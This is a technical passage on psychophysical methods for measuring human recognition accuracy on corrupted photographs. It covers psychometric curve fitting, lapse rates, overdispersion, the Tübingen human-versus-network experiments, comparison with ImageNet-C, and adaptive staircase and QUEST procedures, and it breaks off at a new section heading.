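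## Measuring and fitting human accuracy curves

The simplest way to measure how human accuracy falls as corruption gets stronger is to choose a set of strengths in advance and collect many answers at each. Psychologists call this the method of constant stimuli, and Wichmann and Hill (2001) describe in detail how to fit a curve to the results. Six to eight strengths are usually enough for one corruption type. The mildest should leave people about as accurate as they are on clean images, the strongest should reduce them to guessing, and the others should span the range in between.

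In the eight-strength experiments in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, each observer saw ten pictures from each of the 16 categories at each strength. This makes 1,280 trials, which take 47 minutes without breaks. Every strength had the same mix of categories, so differences in the mix could not make one strength look harder than another. One observer gave 160 answers per strength, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Pooling five observers reduces this to 1.8 points if all the answers are independent.

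Putting most of the corruption strengths close to the expected threshold works badly. In *The psychometric function II*, Wichmann and Hill simulated experiments with two possible answers and seven different ways of spacing six strengths. When all six were close to the threshold, the uncertainty of the results was on average more than twice that of the best spacing. Moving one of the six from 75% correct to 95% correct improved every estimate they checked. The threshold is calculated from the whole fitted curve, and measurements at easy strengths help determine that curve. With 16 possible answers and a few careless errors, their 95% corresponds to about 86% correct.

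In *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016) advise collecting more trials at each strength rather than testing more strengths, and presenting the strengths in random order so that tiredness or practice affects them all alike.

### The psychometric formula

The usual formula for human accuracy at a given corruption strength is:

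accuracy = g + (1 − g − l) × F(strength)

Here g is the guess rate and l is the lapse rate, the error rate that remains even for the easiest pictures. F falls from 1 for very mild corruption to 0 for very strong corruption, so accuracy falls from 1 − l to g. With 16 categories, g is 0.0625, and if l is 0.05, accuracy falls from 95% to 6.25%.

Several S-shaped functions can serve as F. One common choice, the logistic function, can be written as:

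F(x) = 1 / (1 + 361^((x − m) / d))

The threshold m is the strength at which F is 0.5. The width d is the distance between the strengths at which F is 0.95 and 0.05. The constant 361 gives this width because it is 19 squared, and 0.95/0.05 is 19. If m and d are both 60, accuracy is 90.6% at a strength of 30, 50.6% at 60 and 10.7% at 90.

The slope describes how fast accuracy falls, and the curve is steepest at the threshold. In this example, accuracy at that point drops by about 2.2 points for each unit of strength. A curve with half the width would be twice as steep. The slope matters when spacing severity levels because two corruption types can have the same threshold even if one harms recognition gradually and the other almost all at once.

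The halfway point of the curve is at 50.6% correct here, so the two definitions of a threshold nearly coincide, but if l were 0.20, it would be at 43.1%.

### Fitting the curve

Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, looks for the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. If people gave k correct answers out of n at some strength, and a candidate curve predicts an accuracy of p there, that strength contributes:

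k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)

A computer adds up these contributions over all strengths and adjusts m, d and l to make the sum as large as possible, usually keeping the guess rate fixed. For example, if people answered 80 of 160 trials correctly, a curve that predicts 50% makes this result about 26 times as probable as one that predicts 60%. Strengths with more trials automatically count for more, which is an advantage over drawing a line through the percentages by eye.

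Bayesian fitting multiplies the same likelihood by a prior, which expresses how plausible each value was before the experiment. This gives a probability for every combination of parameters rather than a single best curve. In Schütt and colleagues' default settings, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the tested range and less likely to be outside it. Their prior for the lapse rate peaks at zero and has a mean of 9%. These defaults work poorly if the tested strengths don't cover the fall in accuracy, so the range is worth checking in a pilot test.

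The free software Psignifit, described on its University of Tübingen page, runs in MATLAB and Python. In a test on 540 real datasets, version 4 fitted all of them, while an older version crashed on 51. The software's basic curves rise with stimulus strength, but accuracy falls as corruption gets stronger, so the simplest solution is to enter the corruption strengths as negative numbers.

### The bias from ignoring lapses

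Fixing the lapse rate at zero can badly distort the fitted slope, even when people rarely misclick. Wichmann and Hill give an example with two possible answers and 50 trials at each of six stimulus strengths. Their simulated observer is perfect at the easiest strength until the last trial, then blinks and guesses wrongly. This one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the lapse rate is fixed at zero, but letting the lapse rate vary gives a slope of 1.062, almost the same as before the error.

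A single error has such a large effect because a curve without lapses predicts near-perfect accuracy on easy pictures. If it predicts 99.99%, the chance of exactly one error in 50 trials is about 0.5%, compared with 37% if it predicts 98%. A curve without lapses can predict 98% at that strength only by becoming flatter, even if this makes it fit worse elsewhere.

In their larger set of simulations, ignoring lapses made the slope up to 30% too shallow and biased thresholds less. Adding trials didn't remove the bias and made it more misleading, because the reported uncertainty shrank around a wrong value. Letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 0.06 largely removed the bias once an experiment had at least 240 trials in total, though 120 trials were too few for reliable estimates with some spacings.

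The limit of 0.06 suits trained observers who look for simple patterns, but it is too strict for photographs. People also misclassify clean photographs because the object is small, the label is doubtful or the picture disappears too soon. l includes all of these errors, so "lapse rate" is a misleading name for it. If people get 80% right without corruption, l has to be about 0.20, and limiting it to 0.06 makes the fitted curve too wide. Schütt and colleagues found this in 45 of their real datasets, where an older program's 5% limit made it fit wider curves than the data supported. A researcher should therefore include clean pictures among the fixed strengths and let l be as large as the error rate on them.

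### Confidence intervals

A threshold needs a margin of error, especially if the purpose is to compare fog with noise. The textbook formulas for this margin assume large samples and can be quite wrong for a typical experiment with 4 to 10 strengths and 20 to 100 trials at each. Wichmann and Hill recommend the parametric bootstrap instead:

1. Fit a curve to the real answers.
2. Use that curve to simulate a new set of answers with the same strengths and numbers of trials.
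3. Fit a new curve to the simulated answers and note its threshold.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the thresholds.

They added a correction for skewed results and tested whether the choice of F matters by fitting four S-shaped functions to the same simulated data. The choice hardly affected the confidence intervals at the halfway point, but it could change their width by nearly a factor of two where F was 0.2, and by less where F was 0.8. A designer who wants the strength at which people first begin to struggle, or at which almost nobody succeeds, should therefore try several functions and report how much the answer changes.

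Schütt and colleagues cite earlier work showing that bootstrap intervals can still be too narrow. Their Bayesian method produces credible intervals, which contain the threshold with a stated probability given the data and the prior. In simulations with moderately variable observers, the 95% credible intervals contained the curve's true threshold and width in about 92% to 97% of cases.

### Overdispersion

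Both kinds of interval are too narrow if answers vary more than independent trials would. Attention drifts, people get tired, and one answer can influence the next. This extra variation is called overdispersion. Schütt and colleagues model it by letting the true accuracy shift at random from one block of trials to the next. A parameter η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the shifts. For a block of N trials, the variance of the measured accuracy is larger than usual by a factor of:

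1 + (N − 1) × η²

With 160 trials and η = 0.1, this factor is about 2.6, so the block is equivalent to about 62 independent trials. With η = 0.2, it is equivalent to 22, and the standard error near 50% accuracy is almost 11 points, compared with 4 if the trials were independent. Collecting more trials in the same block barely reduces the standard error, because they all share the same shift. Running another session or testing another person reduces it much more.

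These values are fairly pessimistic. Among 489 real datasets on seeing faint patterns, few had an η near 0.2 and none exceeded 0.35. Recognizing photographs may be different, since people vary in how well they know the objects. Schütt and colleagues say that estimating η takes about ten blocks or more, and suggest treating all of one session's trials at a given strength as a block. Testing one observer at eight strengths in a single session gives eight blocks, just short of ten, so a second session is useful.

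### Curves pooled over images

Human accuracy curves for photographs almost always combine many images, which makes them flatter than the curve for any one image. An airplane against a clear sky might still be recognizable at a noise strength of 80, while a small bird in a bush becomes unrecognizable at 40. Between those strengths, some images are recognizable and others aren't, so average accuracy falls slowly even if accuracy on each image drops over a narrow range.

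The size of the effect is easy to calculate if F is a cumulative normal curve for each image and the thresholds of the images are also normally distributed. The pooled curve then has the same shape, with a standard deviation of:

pooled SD = √(SD of one image's curve² + SD of the thresholds²)

Suppose every image's curve has a standard deviation of 10, and the thresholds have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. The pooled curve then has a standard deviation of 22.4, more than twice that of a single image's curve. It reaches its halfway point at a strength of 60, but few images are near their own halfway points there. At that strength, F is about 0.02 for an image with a threshold of 40 and about 0.98 for one with a threshold of 80.

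A pooled curve can't show which of these situations produced it. A set of identical images that each fade gradually, with a standard deviation of 22.4, would give the same average accuracy at every strength. A good fit doesn't rule out large differences between images either. If each trial uses a new, randomly chosen photograph, the number of correct answers varies just as it would if all photographs were equally hard, so a test for overdispersion doesn't detect the differences.

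The pooled curve is the right one for describing average accuracy on a benchmark, because the benchmark also averages over images. But its slope is a poor guide to how suddenly people stop recognizing the dog in a particular image. Estimating curves for single images requires several people to judge the same image at different corruption strengths, with each person seeing it only once. Schütt and colleagues warn against pooling too much when some natural images are much harder than others.

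Fitting a separate curve to every image would take too many trials. A hierarchical model instead assumes that the individual thresholds come from a common distribution, so the estimate for an image with few trials also draws on data from the others. *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* (Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses such models to estimate the uncertainty within and between participants. The same structure would suit photographs, with a threshold for each image as well as each person.

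### The Tübingen experiments

The best-known human accuracy curves for degraded ImageNet photographs come from Geirhos's group at the University of Tübingen. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* is based on 39,680 trials across four tests. Participants classified pictures that were in greyscale, had reduced contrast, were covered in uniform noise, or were eidolons, in which an algorithm scrambles the structure by a controlled amount. Three people took the colour test and five took each of the others. All were students at the university, and one was also an author.

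Removing colour lowered people's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, compared with an average of almost 5 for three networks. In the contrast test, people and the two better networks scored 91% to 94% at full contrast. At 1% contrast, people's accuracy fell to chance level, while one network, VGG-16, still scored 17.5%.

Noise gave the most striking result. The researchers added a random number between −w and w to each pixel, where w is the noise width and pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

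| Accuracy | No noise | Noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people without noise, but adding noise lowered its accuracy by almost 46 percentage points and theirs by about 5. People's accuracy fell to about 46% at a noise width of 0.35, while the networks' accuracy fell that far at widths of 0.06 to 0.10. The networks also began to give the same answer to almost everything. At a width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures and VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63%. People continued to spread their answers over the categories.

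At one intermediate strength of eidolon distortion, people scored 75% and the networks averaged 38%. Accuracies in this test followed the S-shaped curve that the psychometric formula assumes. The human advantage is hard to explain by experience, because people have presumably never seen eidolons, although they have seen plenty of fog and snow.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* extended the work to twelve distortions and 82,880 trials, with five or six observers in most experiments. The new distortions were blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), rotation, inverted colours and two manipulations of the picture's spatial frequencies. People were more robust than ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet in nearly every case, by a small margin for low contrast and a large one for noise, blur and rotation.

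Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on the distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion was more accurate than people on that distortion, often by a wide margin, but didn't become robust in general. After training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, a network's accuracy on uniform noise was at chance, although the two noises look similar to a person. Even networks trained on eight kinds of pictures at once scored only 11% to 14% on whichever of the two noises was missing from their training.

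These comparisons cover networks from 2012 to 2016 and shouldn't be applied to current models. The human measurements are much less dated, and they are freely available.

### A worked example with uniform noise

Neither paper fits psychometric curves, and *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* uses linear interpolation for its 50% thresholds. Its text gives four human accuracies for noise: 80.5% at a width of 0, 75.1% at 0.1, 45.6% at 0.35 and 16.8% at 0.6. Interpolating between the accuracies at 0.1 and 0.35 gives a 50% threshold at a width of about 0.31. The researchers also tested a width of 0.2 but show that result only in a graph. Using it would change the estimate little, because 50% is close to the accuracy measured at 0.35.

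The same four numbers can be fitted with the psychometric formula. A convenient choice here is F(w) = 2^(−(w/m)²), which is exactly 1 without noise and 0.5 at the threshold m. The guess rate is 0.0625. Setting l to 0.20 and m to 0.36 gives a close match:

| Noise width | 0 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 80.5% | 75.1% | 45.6% | 16.8% |
| Fitted accuracy | 80.0% | 76.2% | 44.6% | 17.0% |

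All four differences are about 1 point or less, well within what chance would produce with 800 answers per strength. The fitted curve passes through 50% correct at a width of 0.31, as the straight line does. Its halfway point is at 0.36, where people are 43% correct. These two thresholds differ by about 15%, although they describe the same data, because people made so many errors on pictures without noise.

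Four points are too few to establish that this F is the true shape. The last point is also slightly suspect, because 17% of the pixels at a width of 0.6 went beyond black or white and had to be clipped, which changes the noise. Near the threshold, accuracy falls by about 12 points for each 0.1 of width, so a standard error of 1.8 points corresponds to about 0.015 in width. This margin of error is uncertain because it treats 800 answers from five people as independent. The published error bars show the full range across observers, and a proper analysis would fit each observer separately.

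The researchers drew a separate random selection for each observer from a pool of 213,555 images, so few photographs were seen by more than one person. This protects the average against an unlucky choice of pictures, but it leaves too little data on each photograph to tell how much differences between photographs affect the curve.

### What carries over to ImageNet-C

Uniform noise at the threshold width of 0.31 has a standard deviation of 0.31/√3, or 0.18, the same as level 3 Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. This doesn't imply that people get half of the level 3 pictures wrong, because the pictures in the experiment were much fainter relative to the noise than those in ImageNet-C. Before adding the noise, the researchers converted every picture to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30%, so that most noise widths would need no clipping.

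If accuracy depended only on the ratio of noise to contrast, the equivalent noise for a full-contrast picture would have a standard deviation of 0.18/0.3 = 0.60, well above the 0.38 of level 5. ImageNet-C also keeps the colours and adds separate noise to each colour channel, which partly cancels out in the overall brightness. These differences suggest that people would do better than 50% on level 5 noise in a similar test. But the calculation ignores clipping, which would be severe at 0.60, so an experiment is still needed.

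The other distortions vary in how closely they match ImageNet-C:

| Human experiment | Nearest ImageNet-C type | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast from 100% to 1% | Contrast | Greyscale; fades towards mid-grey |
| Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Greyscale at 30% contrast; different noise distribution |
| Gaussian blur | Defocus blur, and the extra type Gaussian blur | Greyscale; few strengths in the relevant range |
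| Eidolons | Loosely, glass blur and elastic transformation | Different algorithm and parameters |
| Greyscale, inverted colours, rotation, high-pass filtering, changes to spatial frequencies | None | |

Contrast is the closest match between the human test and ImageNet-C. The human test includes images with 30%, 10% and 5% of their contrast, the same amounts that ImageNet-C keeps at levels 2, 4 and 5. A researcher can use the human accuracy at these strengths, which is in the public data, as a first estimate. Human accuracy on ImageNet-C could be somewhat higher, because ImageNet-C fades pictures towards their own average colour rather than mid-grey and keeps some colour.

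When Geirhos and colleagues replaced JPEG files with lossless ones in the contrast test, accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 points for three observers and by 8.8 points for VGG-16, mostly at low contrast. The official ImageNet-C images are JPEGs, so thresholds measured on lossless images may slightly overestimate how much corruption people can tolerate in them. The same might be true for fog, which also reduces contrast.

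For blur, the human test used standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 40 pixels. A blurring disc spreads light about as widely as a Gaussian whose standard deviation is half the disc's radius, so the defocus levels correspond to standard deviations of roughly 1.5 to 5 pixels. The 3-pixel measurement is close to level 3, and the 5-pixel measurement is close to level 5. Human accuracy at level 4 would have to be interpolated between these two, and accuracy at levels 1 and 2 between the 1-pixel and 3-pixel measurements.

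Comparing the noise and blur thresholds with each other is riskier still. Between those two experiments, Geirhos and colleagues quadrupled the mask's contrast and reduced the images from 256 to 224 pixels. These changes could explain part of any difference between the two curves.

Neither paper has human data for snow, frost, fog, brightness, pixelation, JPEG compression as a separate corruption, motion blur or zoom blur. Salt-and-pepper noise, the counterpart of impulse noise, appears only in the network tests. The researchers expected people to handle it about as well as uniform noise, but based this on informal comparison.

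## Adaptive procedures for finding a threshold

Six to eight fixed corruption strengths are enough to estimate the threshold when a researcher already knows roughly where human accuracy falls. Otherwise, the strengths have to span a wide range, and many trials use pictures that almost everyone or almost no one recognizes, which provide little information about the threshold. An adaptive procedure chooses each strength based on the observer's earlier answers, so most trials are near the threshold.

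Watson and Fitzhugh (1990), in *The method of constant stimuli is inefficient*, simulated a task with two possible answers, in which the experimenter knew the threshold only to within about a factor of two. Accuracy went from 51% to 99% over a fivefold range of strengths, but the best fixed design had to spread its five strengths over a sixfold range, so at least one was always useless. An adaptive method called QUEST matched the precision of 60 fixed-strength trials in only about 17. Watson co-invented QUEST, but another group also found an advantage for adaptive methods in later simulations. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, found the best adaptive methods 3.6 times as precise as fixed strengths after 120 trials.

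An earlier simulation by Simpson had found fixed strengths as efficient as adaptive procedures. Watson and Fitzhugh attribute the disagreement to Simpson's assumption that the range of strengths always contained the threshold. Researchers can't guarantee this for a new corruption type, but it's realistic for contrast reduction, where the Tübingen data already show roughly where people fail. An adaptive procedure would therefore save fewer trials there. A researcher who only wants to know how well people do on level 5 fog can test them at that level alone.

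Wichmann and Hill found that six strengths close to the threshold work badly for estimating the whole curve, but trials near the threshold work well for estimating the threshold alone. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) shows that the best placement depends on the goal. If F is a cumulative normal curve, trials exactly at the halfway point are best for estimating the threshold alone, and trials about 1.6 standard deviations to either side are best for estimating the slope alone. Trials one standard deviation to either side are a good compromise, with about 70% of the maximum information on each.

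### Staircases

The simplest adaptive procedure is a staircase, which makes the task harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. For a corruption, it works like this:

1. Start at the best guess for the threshold.
2. After a correct answer, increase the corruption by one step. After a wrong answer, reduce it by one step.
3. Note each reversal, a strength at which the direction changes.
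4. Stop after at least six or eight reversals and average the strengths at an even number of them.

Suppose the noise starts at a standard deviation of 60 and changes in steps of 10. An observer is right at 60 and 70, wrong at 80 and 70, right at 60, wrong at 70, right at 60 and 70, wrong at 80, 70 and 60, and right at 50. The reversals are at 80, 60, 70, 60, 80 and 50. The estimate after these 12 trials is the average of the reversals, about 67.

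The step size matters most when the starting guess is poor. Steps that are too small use up trials on the way to the threshold, and steps that are too large jump back and forth across it without testing close to it. Levitt recommends starting with large steps and making them smaller. For a scheme in which the steps shrink steadily, he reports that a first step twice the ideal size reduces efficiency by 25%, while one half the ideal size eliminates nearly all of it. A practical version halves the step once, after the third run (a run is a series of steps in one direction).

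### The accuracy at which a staircase settles

A staircase settles at the corruption strength where a harder step and an easier step are equally likely. Under the simple one-up/one-down rule, a correct answer leads to a harder step and a wrong answer to an easier one, so the staircase settles where the probability p of a correct answer is 0.5.

Other rules require several correct answers in a row before the task gets harder. In a two-down/one-up staircase, the task gets harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after one error. (The names come from tests in which "down" means a weaker signal, but here it means more corruption.) If the chance of a correct answer is p, the chance of two in a row is p², so the staircase settles where p² = 0.5, or p = 0.707. A three-down/one-up staircase settles where p³ = 0.5, or p = 0.794.

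| Rule | Accuracy at which it settles | Recognized share, 16 options | Recognized share, 2 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-up/one-down | 50% | 47% | 0% |
| Two-down/one-up | 70.7% | 69% | 41% |
| Three-down/one-up | 79.4% | 78% | 59% |

The last two columns apply the usual correction for guessing and show why one-up/one-down works with 16 options but not with two. When the noise is too strong for people to see anything else, they guess wrong 15 times out of 16 with 16 options, so the staircase quickly returns to milder noise, but with two options they are right half the time, so harder and easier steps are equally likely and the staircase wanders.

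With photographs, the higher targets have the opposite problem, because people also make mistakes on clean pictures. The curve fitted to the Tübingen noise data starts at 80% accuracy and falls to 79.4% at a noise width of 0.04, 70.7% at 0.16 and 50% at 0.31. A three-down/one-up staircase, which targets 79.4%, would therefore spend most of its trials on almost clean pictures. For 16 everyday categories shown briefly, one-up/one-down is the better choice.

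### QUEST

A staircase chooses the next strength from the last few answers. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli introduced in 1983, uses all of them. It keeps a list of possible thresholds with a probability for each, and updates every probability after each answer using Bayes' rule:

new probability of T = old probability of T × chance of this answer if the threshold is T / total

The total is the sum of the products over all possible thresholds, so the new probabilities, called the posterior, add up to 1. QUEST then shows the next picture at the threshold with the highest posterior probability.

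QUEST calculates the chance of each answer from a psychometric curve. It assumes that the curve's shape is known and only its position is uncertain, that the threshold doesn't change during the test, and that answers are independent. QUEST normally uses the logarithm of the strength, but a linear scale makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

In the following invented run, an observer chooses from 16 categories. The researcher considers five possible thresholds for Gaussian noise: standard deviations of 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120. The curve is the logistic function from the previous section with a width of 60 and a lapse rate of 5%, which gives these chances of a correct answer:

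| Noise strength minus threshold | −40 | −20 | 0 | +20 | +40 | +60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 93% | 84% | 51% | 17% | 8% | 6% |

Before the test, the researcher gives a threshold of 80 a probability of 40%, the highest of the five candidates, so the first picture has noise of strength 80. The observer names the object correctly. If the threshold is 80, the chance of a correct answer is 0.51, and multiplying the initial probability by this chance gives 0.40 × 0.51 = 0.204. The products for all five thresholds are 0.008, 0.034, 0.204, 0.168 and 0.093, which add up to 0.507. Dividing each product by 0.507 gives the updated probabilities in the second row of the table.

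| Answer | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | Next strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 80 |
| Correct at 80 | 2% | 7% | 40% | 33% | 18% | 80 |
| Correct at 80 | 0% | 2% | 31% | 42% | 26% | 100 |
| Wrong at 100 | 0% | 3% | 49% | 39% | 8% | 80 |
| Wrong at 80 | 1% | 7% | 71% | 19% | 2% | 80 |

After four answers, the most probable threshold is 80 and the posterior mean is 83. A real run would use a much finer grid and more trials, but the calculation is the same.

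The first correct answer made higher thresholds more likely, but the next strength stayed the same because the peak of the posterior hadn't moved. The posterior's average, however, had already risen to 92. King-Smith and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, tested ZEST, a variation that places each trial at the average instead of the peak. In simulations of up to 20 trials, ZEST gave more precise thresholds than the original rule.

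### The psi method and QUEST+

The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates the slope as well as the threshold. It keeps a list of possible pairs of values, such as a threshold of 80 with a width of 60, and updates the probability of each pair after each response. It then chooses the strength for the next picture that is expected to reduce the uncertainty about both values the most.

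Uncertainty is measurable as entropy, the sum of −q × log₂(q) over all the probabilities q on the list. Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. For each candidate strength, the psi method calculates:

expected entropy = P(correct) × entropy after a correct answer + P(wrong) × entropy after a wrong answer

It then shows the picture at the strength with the lowest expected entropy. At the start of the run above, the entropy is 2.12 bits. A picture at strength 80 would reduce it by an average of 0.26 bits, more than any of the other four strengths. A picture at 40 would reduce it by only 0.08 bits, because the observer would probably answer correctly whatever the threshold was.

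*Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* reports that estimating a threshold took about 30 trials, while estimating a slope with comparable accuracy took about 500. A short adaptive run is therefore well suited to finding the corruption severity at which people fail to recognize images, but poorly suited to measuring how sharply their accuracy drops as severity increases.

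*QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) extends the same approach to any number of stimulus dimensions, curve parameters and possible answers. It could estimate the lapse rate along with the threshold, which would be useful for photographs. It could also use the observer's actual choice instead of only whether it was correct. Calling a noisy dog a cat rather than a truck suggests that some of the animal was still visible. Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, developed a related method for several answers. In simulations based on data from monkeys judging motion, it needed substantially fewer trials than choosing stimuli at random. With 16 categories, however, a full model of which categories get confused has far more parameters than a single threshold, so scoring answers as right or wrong is more practical for a short test.

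### A new photograph on every trial

Adaptive procedures come from experiments in which an observer can see the same faint pattern hundreds of times. However, an observer should see each photograph only once, so every trial needs a new one. The resulting threshold is therefore for a population of images. It is the noise level at which an observer correctly names half of the photographs drawn from that population.

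The staircase targets still hold when photographs differ in difficulty, provided each trial draws one at random. Suppose that at some corruption strength an observer always recognizes half of the photographs and never recognizes the other half, so the probability of recognition, p, is 50%. The observer will recognize both of two randomly chosen photographs 25% of the time, which is p², as the two-down/one-up rule requires. If the staircase showed the same photograph twice, both answers would be correct 50% of the time, and the staircase would settle at this strength instead of the one where p is 70.7%.

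But changing the photograph on every trial makes the threshold harder to estimate. In the earlier example of a pooled curve, the standard deviation was 10 for each image's curve and 22.4 for the pooled curve. The number of trials needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the experiment needs about five times as many. Even with perfectly placed trials and no guessing, reaching a standard error of 4 takes about 49 trials instead of 10.

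A Bayesian procedure has to account for this extra variation. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* warns that fixing the slope at the wrong value can bias the threshold estimate. When the photograph changes between trials, the relevant slope is the flatter slope of the pooled curve.

The lapse rate needs even more care. QUEST users often set it to 1% or 2%, which is far too low for photographs if people misclassify 20% of the clean ones. Suppose an observer in the run above misses a picture with noise of only 40. This one answer favours a threshold of 40 over 120 by about 46 to 1 with a lapse rate of 1%, but by only about 3 to 1 with a rate of 20%. If the rate is too low, one bad label early in a short run can hold the estimate down for many trials.

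### Corruptions without a smooth scale

An adaptive procedure needs strengths between the five ImageNet-C levels, because a staircase that can only move between whole levels can't locate a threshold precisely. Researchers can generate noise or contrast at any strength, but fog has two settings, so each new strength needs a value for both. Press and colleagues interpolated the ImageNet-C parameters in steps of 0.25, which would give 17 strengths from level 1 to level 5.

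If the images already exist, the procedure can use the available strength nearest to the one it selects. *Rapid Estimation of Gustatory Sensitivity Thresholds with SIAM and QUEST* did this with tastes because the researchers had prepared only a limited set of concentrations. The Bayesian update should then use the strength the observer actually saw.

A more serious problem arises if accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the strength rises. Of several common assumptions about psychometric curves, Levitt considers only one essential to a staircase, which is that accuracy changes in one direction over the range tested. Elastic transformation may violate this, because people might do worse at level 2, which has larger displacements, than at level 3. A person who makes a mistake at level 3 would then get a harder picture at level 2, probably make another mistake, and end up at level 1. The staircase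 could settle between levels 1 and 2 even if most people can recognize objects at level 3.

Chopin and colleagues simulated this kind of failure for depth perception, where people can't judge depth differences that are too small or too large. When the observer's accuracy rose and then fell but the method assumed it would change in only one direction, the median error in the threshold exceeded 4,000%, and extra trials barely helped. Curves that allowed for the fall brought the median bias below 5%. The 4,000% figure is specific to their task and its very wide range of strengths, but extra trials won't correct a wrong assumption about direction in other tasks either.

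Their remedy won't work for elastic transformation without changes, since its curve may dip at level 2 and then recover. Testing all five levels directly is safer, as is building a new scale that varies only one setting. Brightness also needs a quick check at fixed strengths, since brightening can help in dark photographs. The procedure only requires that average accuracy over all the photographs still fall steadily.

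### Interleaved runs and shared image thresholds

The computer can interleave several runs by choosing at random which one supplies the next picture. Levitt recommends this because an observer who works out the rule can anticipate what comes next. For ImageNet-C, interleaving also spreads the effects of tiredness and practice evenly over the corruption types. Within each run, the computer should pick the photograph at random before it looks up the strength, so that pictures of one class, such as elephants, don't appear mostly with heavy noise.

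*Psychophysics with children* is a useful model, although its participants judged speed rather than recognizing objects. The researchers interleaved two QUEST runs of 32 trials each and included 16 randomly placed catch trials. They also added small random shifts to the stimulus strengths that QUEST suggested, partly to keep participants from getting frustrated by many difficult trials in a row. In an experiment with photographs, uncorrupted images could serve as the catch trials.

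Two runs of 30 trials for each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types would require 900 different photographs per person. At six seconds each, the trials would take an hour and a half, which would fit into two sessions. Running each type twice also provides a check, because the two thresholds should agree within their margins of error.

Another arrangement can estimate a threshold for each photograph. The computer keeps a separate posterior for every photograph under each corruption type and updates it with answers from many people. If the first person recognizes a photograph of a German shepherd at a noise strength of 80, the second might see it at 92. After 30 people, the photograph has 30 answers at well-chosen strengths.

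This requires far more answers and people. For 100 photographs and 15 corruption types, collecting 30 answers per combination means 45,000 answers in total. That takes 450 people, because each person can judge a photograph under only one corruption type. Each person also needs a parameter, as in a hierarchical model, because people differ in ability. *jsQuestPlus*, a free library that runs QUEST+ in a web browser, makes online testing easier, but the browsers would still have to send their answers to a shared server.

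Whichever arrangement researchers choose, they should finish with a check at fixed strengths. They could show new photographs to new people at the estimated 50% threshold and count the correct answers. With 200 answers, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 35% would be clear evidence that something had gone wrong. Adding one lower and one higher strength would also test the assumed slope. Reserving some trials from the start helps too. *The relative contribution of color and material in object selection*, which used QUEST+ to study how people match objects, chose the stimuli at random in 30 of every 270 trials.

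### Tests on photographs and neural networks

Dodge and Karam's experiments with photographs of dogs and other animals were adaptive in a limited sense, because a person saw a weaker distortion of the same photograph only after failing on a stronger one. This resembles what Levitt calls the method of limits, which starts on one side of the threshold and stops when the answer first changes. He criticizes the method because most trials are far from the threshold and the results depend on the starting point and step size. Both criticisms apply here, and the repeated views of each photograph are a further problem.

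*PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) applies psychophysical methods to neural networks, using software that plots a network's accuracy against the strength of a distortion. The software supports adaptive testing in principle, but the experiments used fixed strengths. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the researchers found the training image that a network classified most confidently and distorted it at 200 strengths, from very mild to very strong. With five networks, this took about a million images per distortion and nine million in total. The distortions included Gaussian blur, salt-and-pepper noise, brightness and contrast.

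Fixed strengths make sense for testing a network, which can classify the same image at 200 strengths without tiring or remembering it. This gives a detailed curve for every image. People do tire and remember images, so getting even a rough curve from them requires an efficient procedure.

The human part of the study was much smaller, with 24 people doing five trials each at a single strength of each distortion. RichardWebster and colleagues showed each picture for 50 ms, gave people unlimited time to answer, and used each class only once per person. In the classification task, people chose from three options, because 1,000 would have been impractical. People beat the networks in most comparisons but did worse on pictures with reduced contrast or increased brightness.

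With 120 answers per condition, the standard error can be as high as 4.6 points, and testing a single strength can't locate a threshold. The team also chose the photographs from those VGG-16 classified most confidently, which favoured the networks. The result for reduced contrast therefore isn't strong evidence against the Tübingen finding that people were slightly more robust to it.

*Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models (2020)* describes later work along these lines, including a face recognition study and DeepMind's Psychlab, in which people and AI agents take the same visual tests. None of this work uses an adaptive procedure to calibrate ImageNet-C, and the closest human data, from Tübingen, were measured at fixed distortion strengths.

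## Human thresholds expressed on an image quality scale

Human thresholds for different corruption types are measured in different units, such as standard deviation for noise and share of the original contrast for fading. To make them comparable, a group at the University of Toronto plotted human accuracy for many corruption types against a single scale, visual change (1 − VIF). At a visual change of 0.7, about 70% of the information an observer could extract from the original is gone.

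If visual change measured how hard images are for people to recognize, their accuracy would start to fall at the same amount of visual change under every corruption. The Toronto experiments can test this.

### Telling cars from other objects

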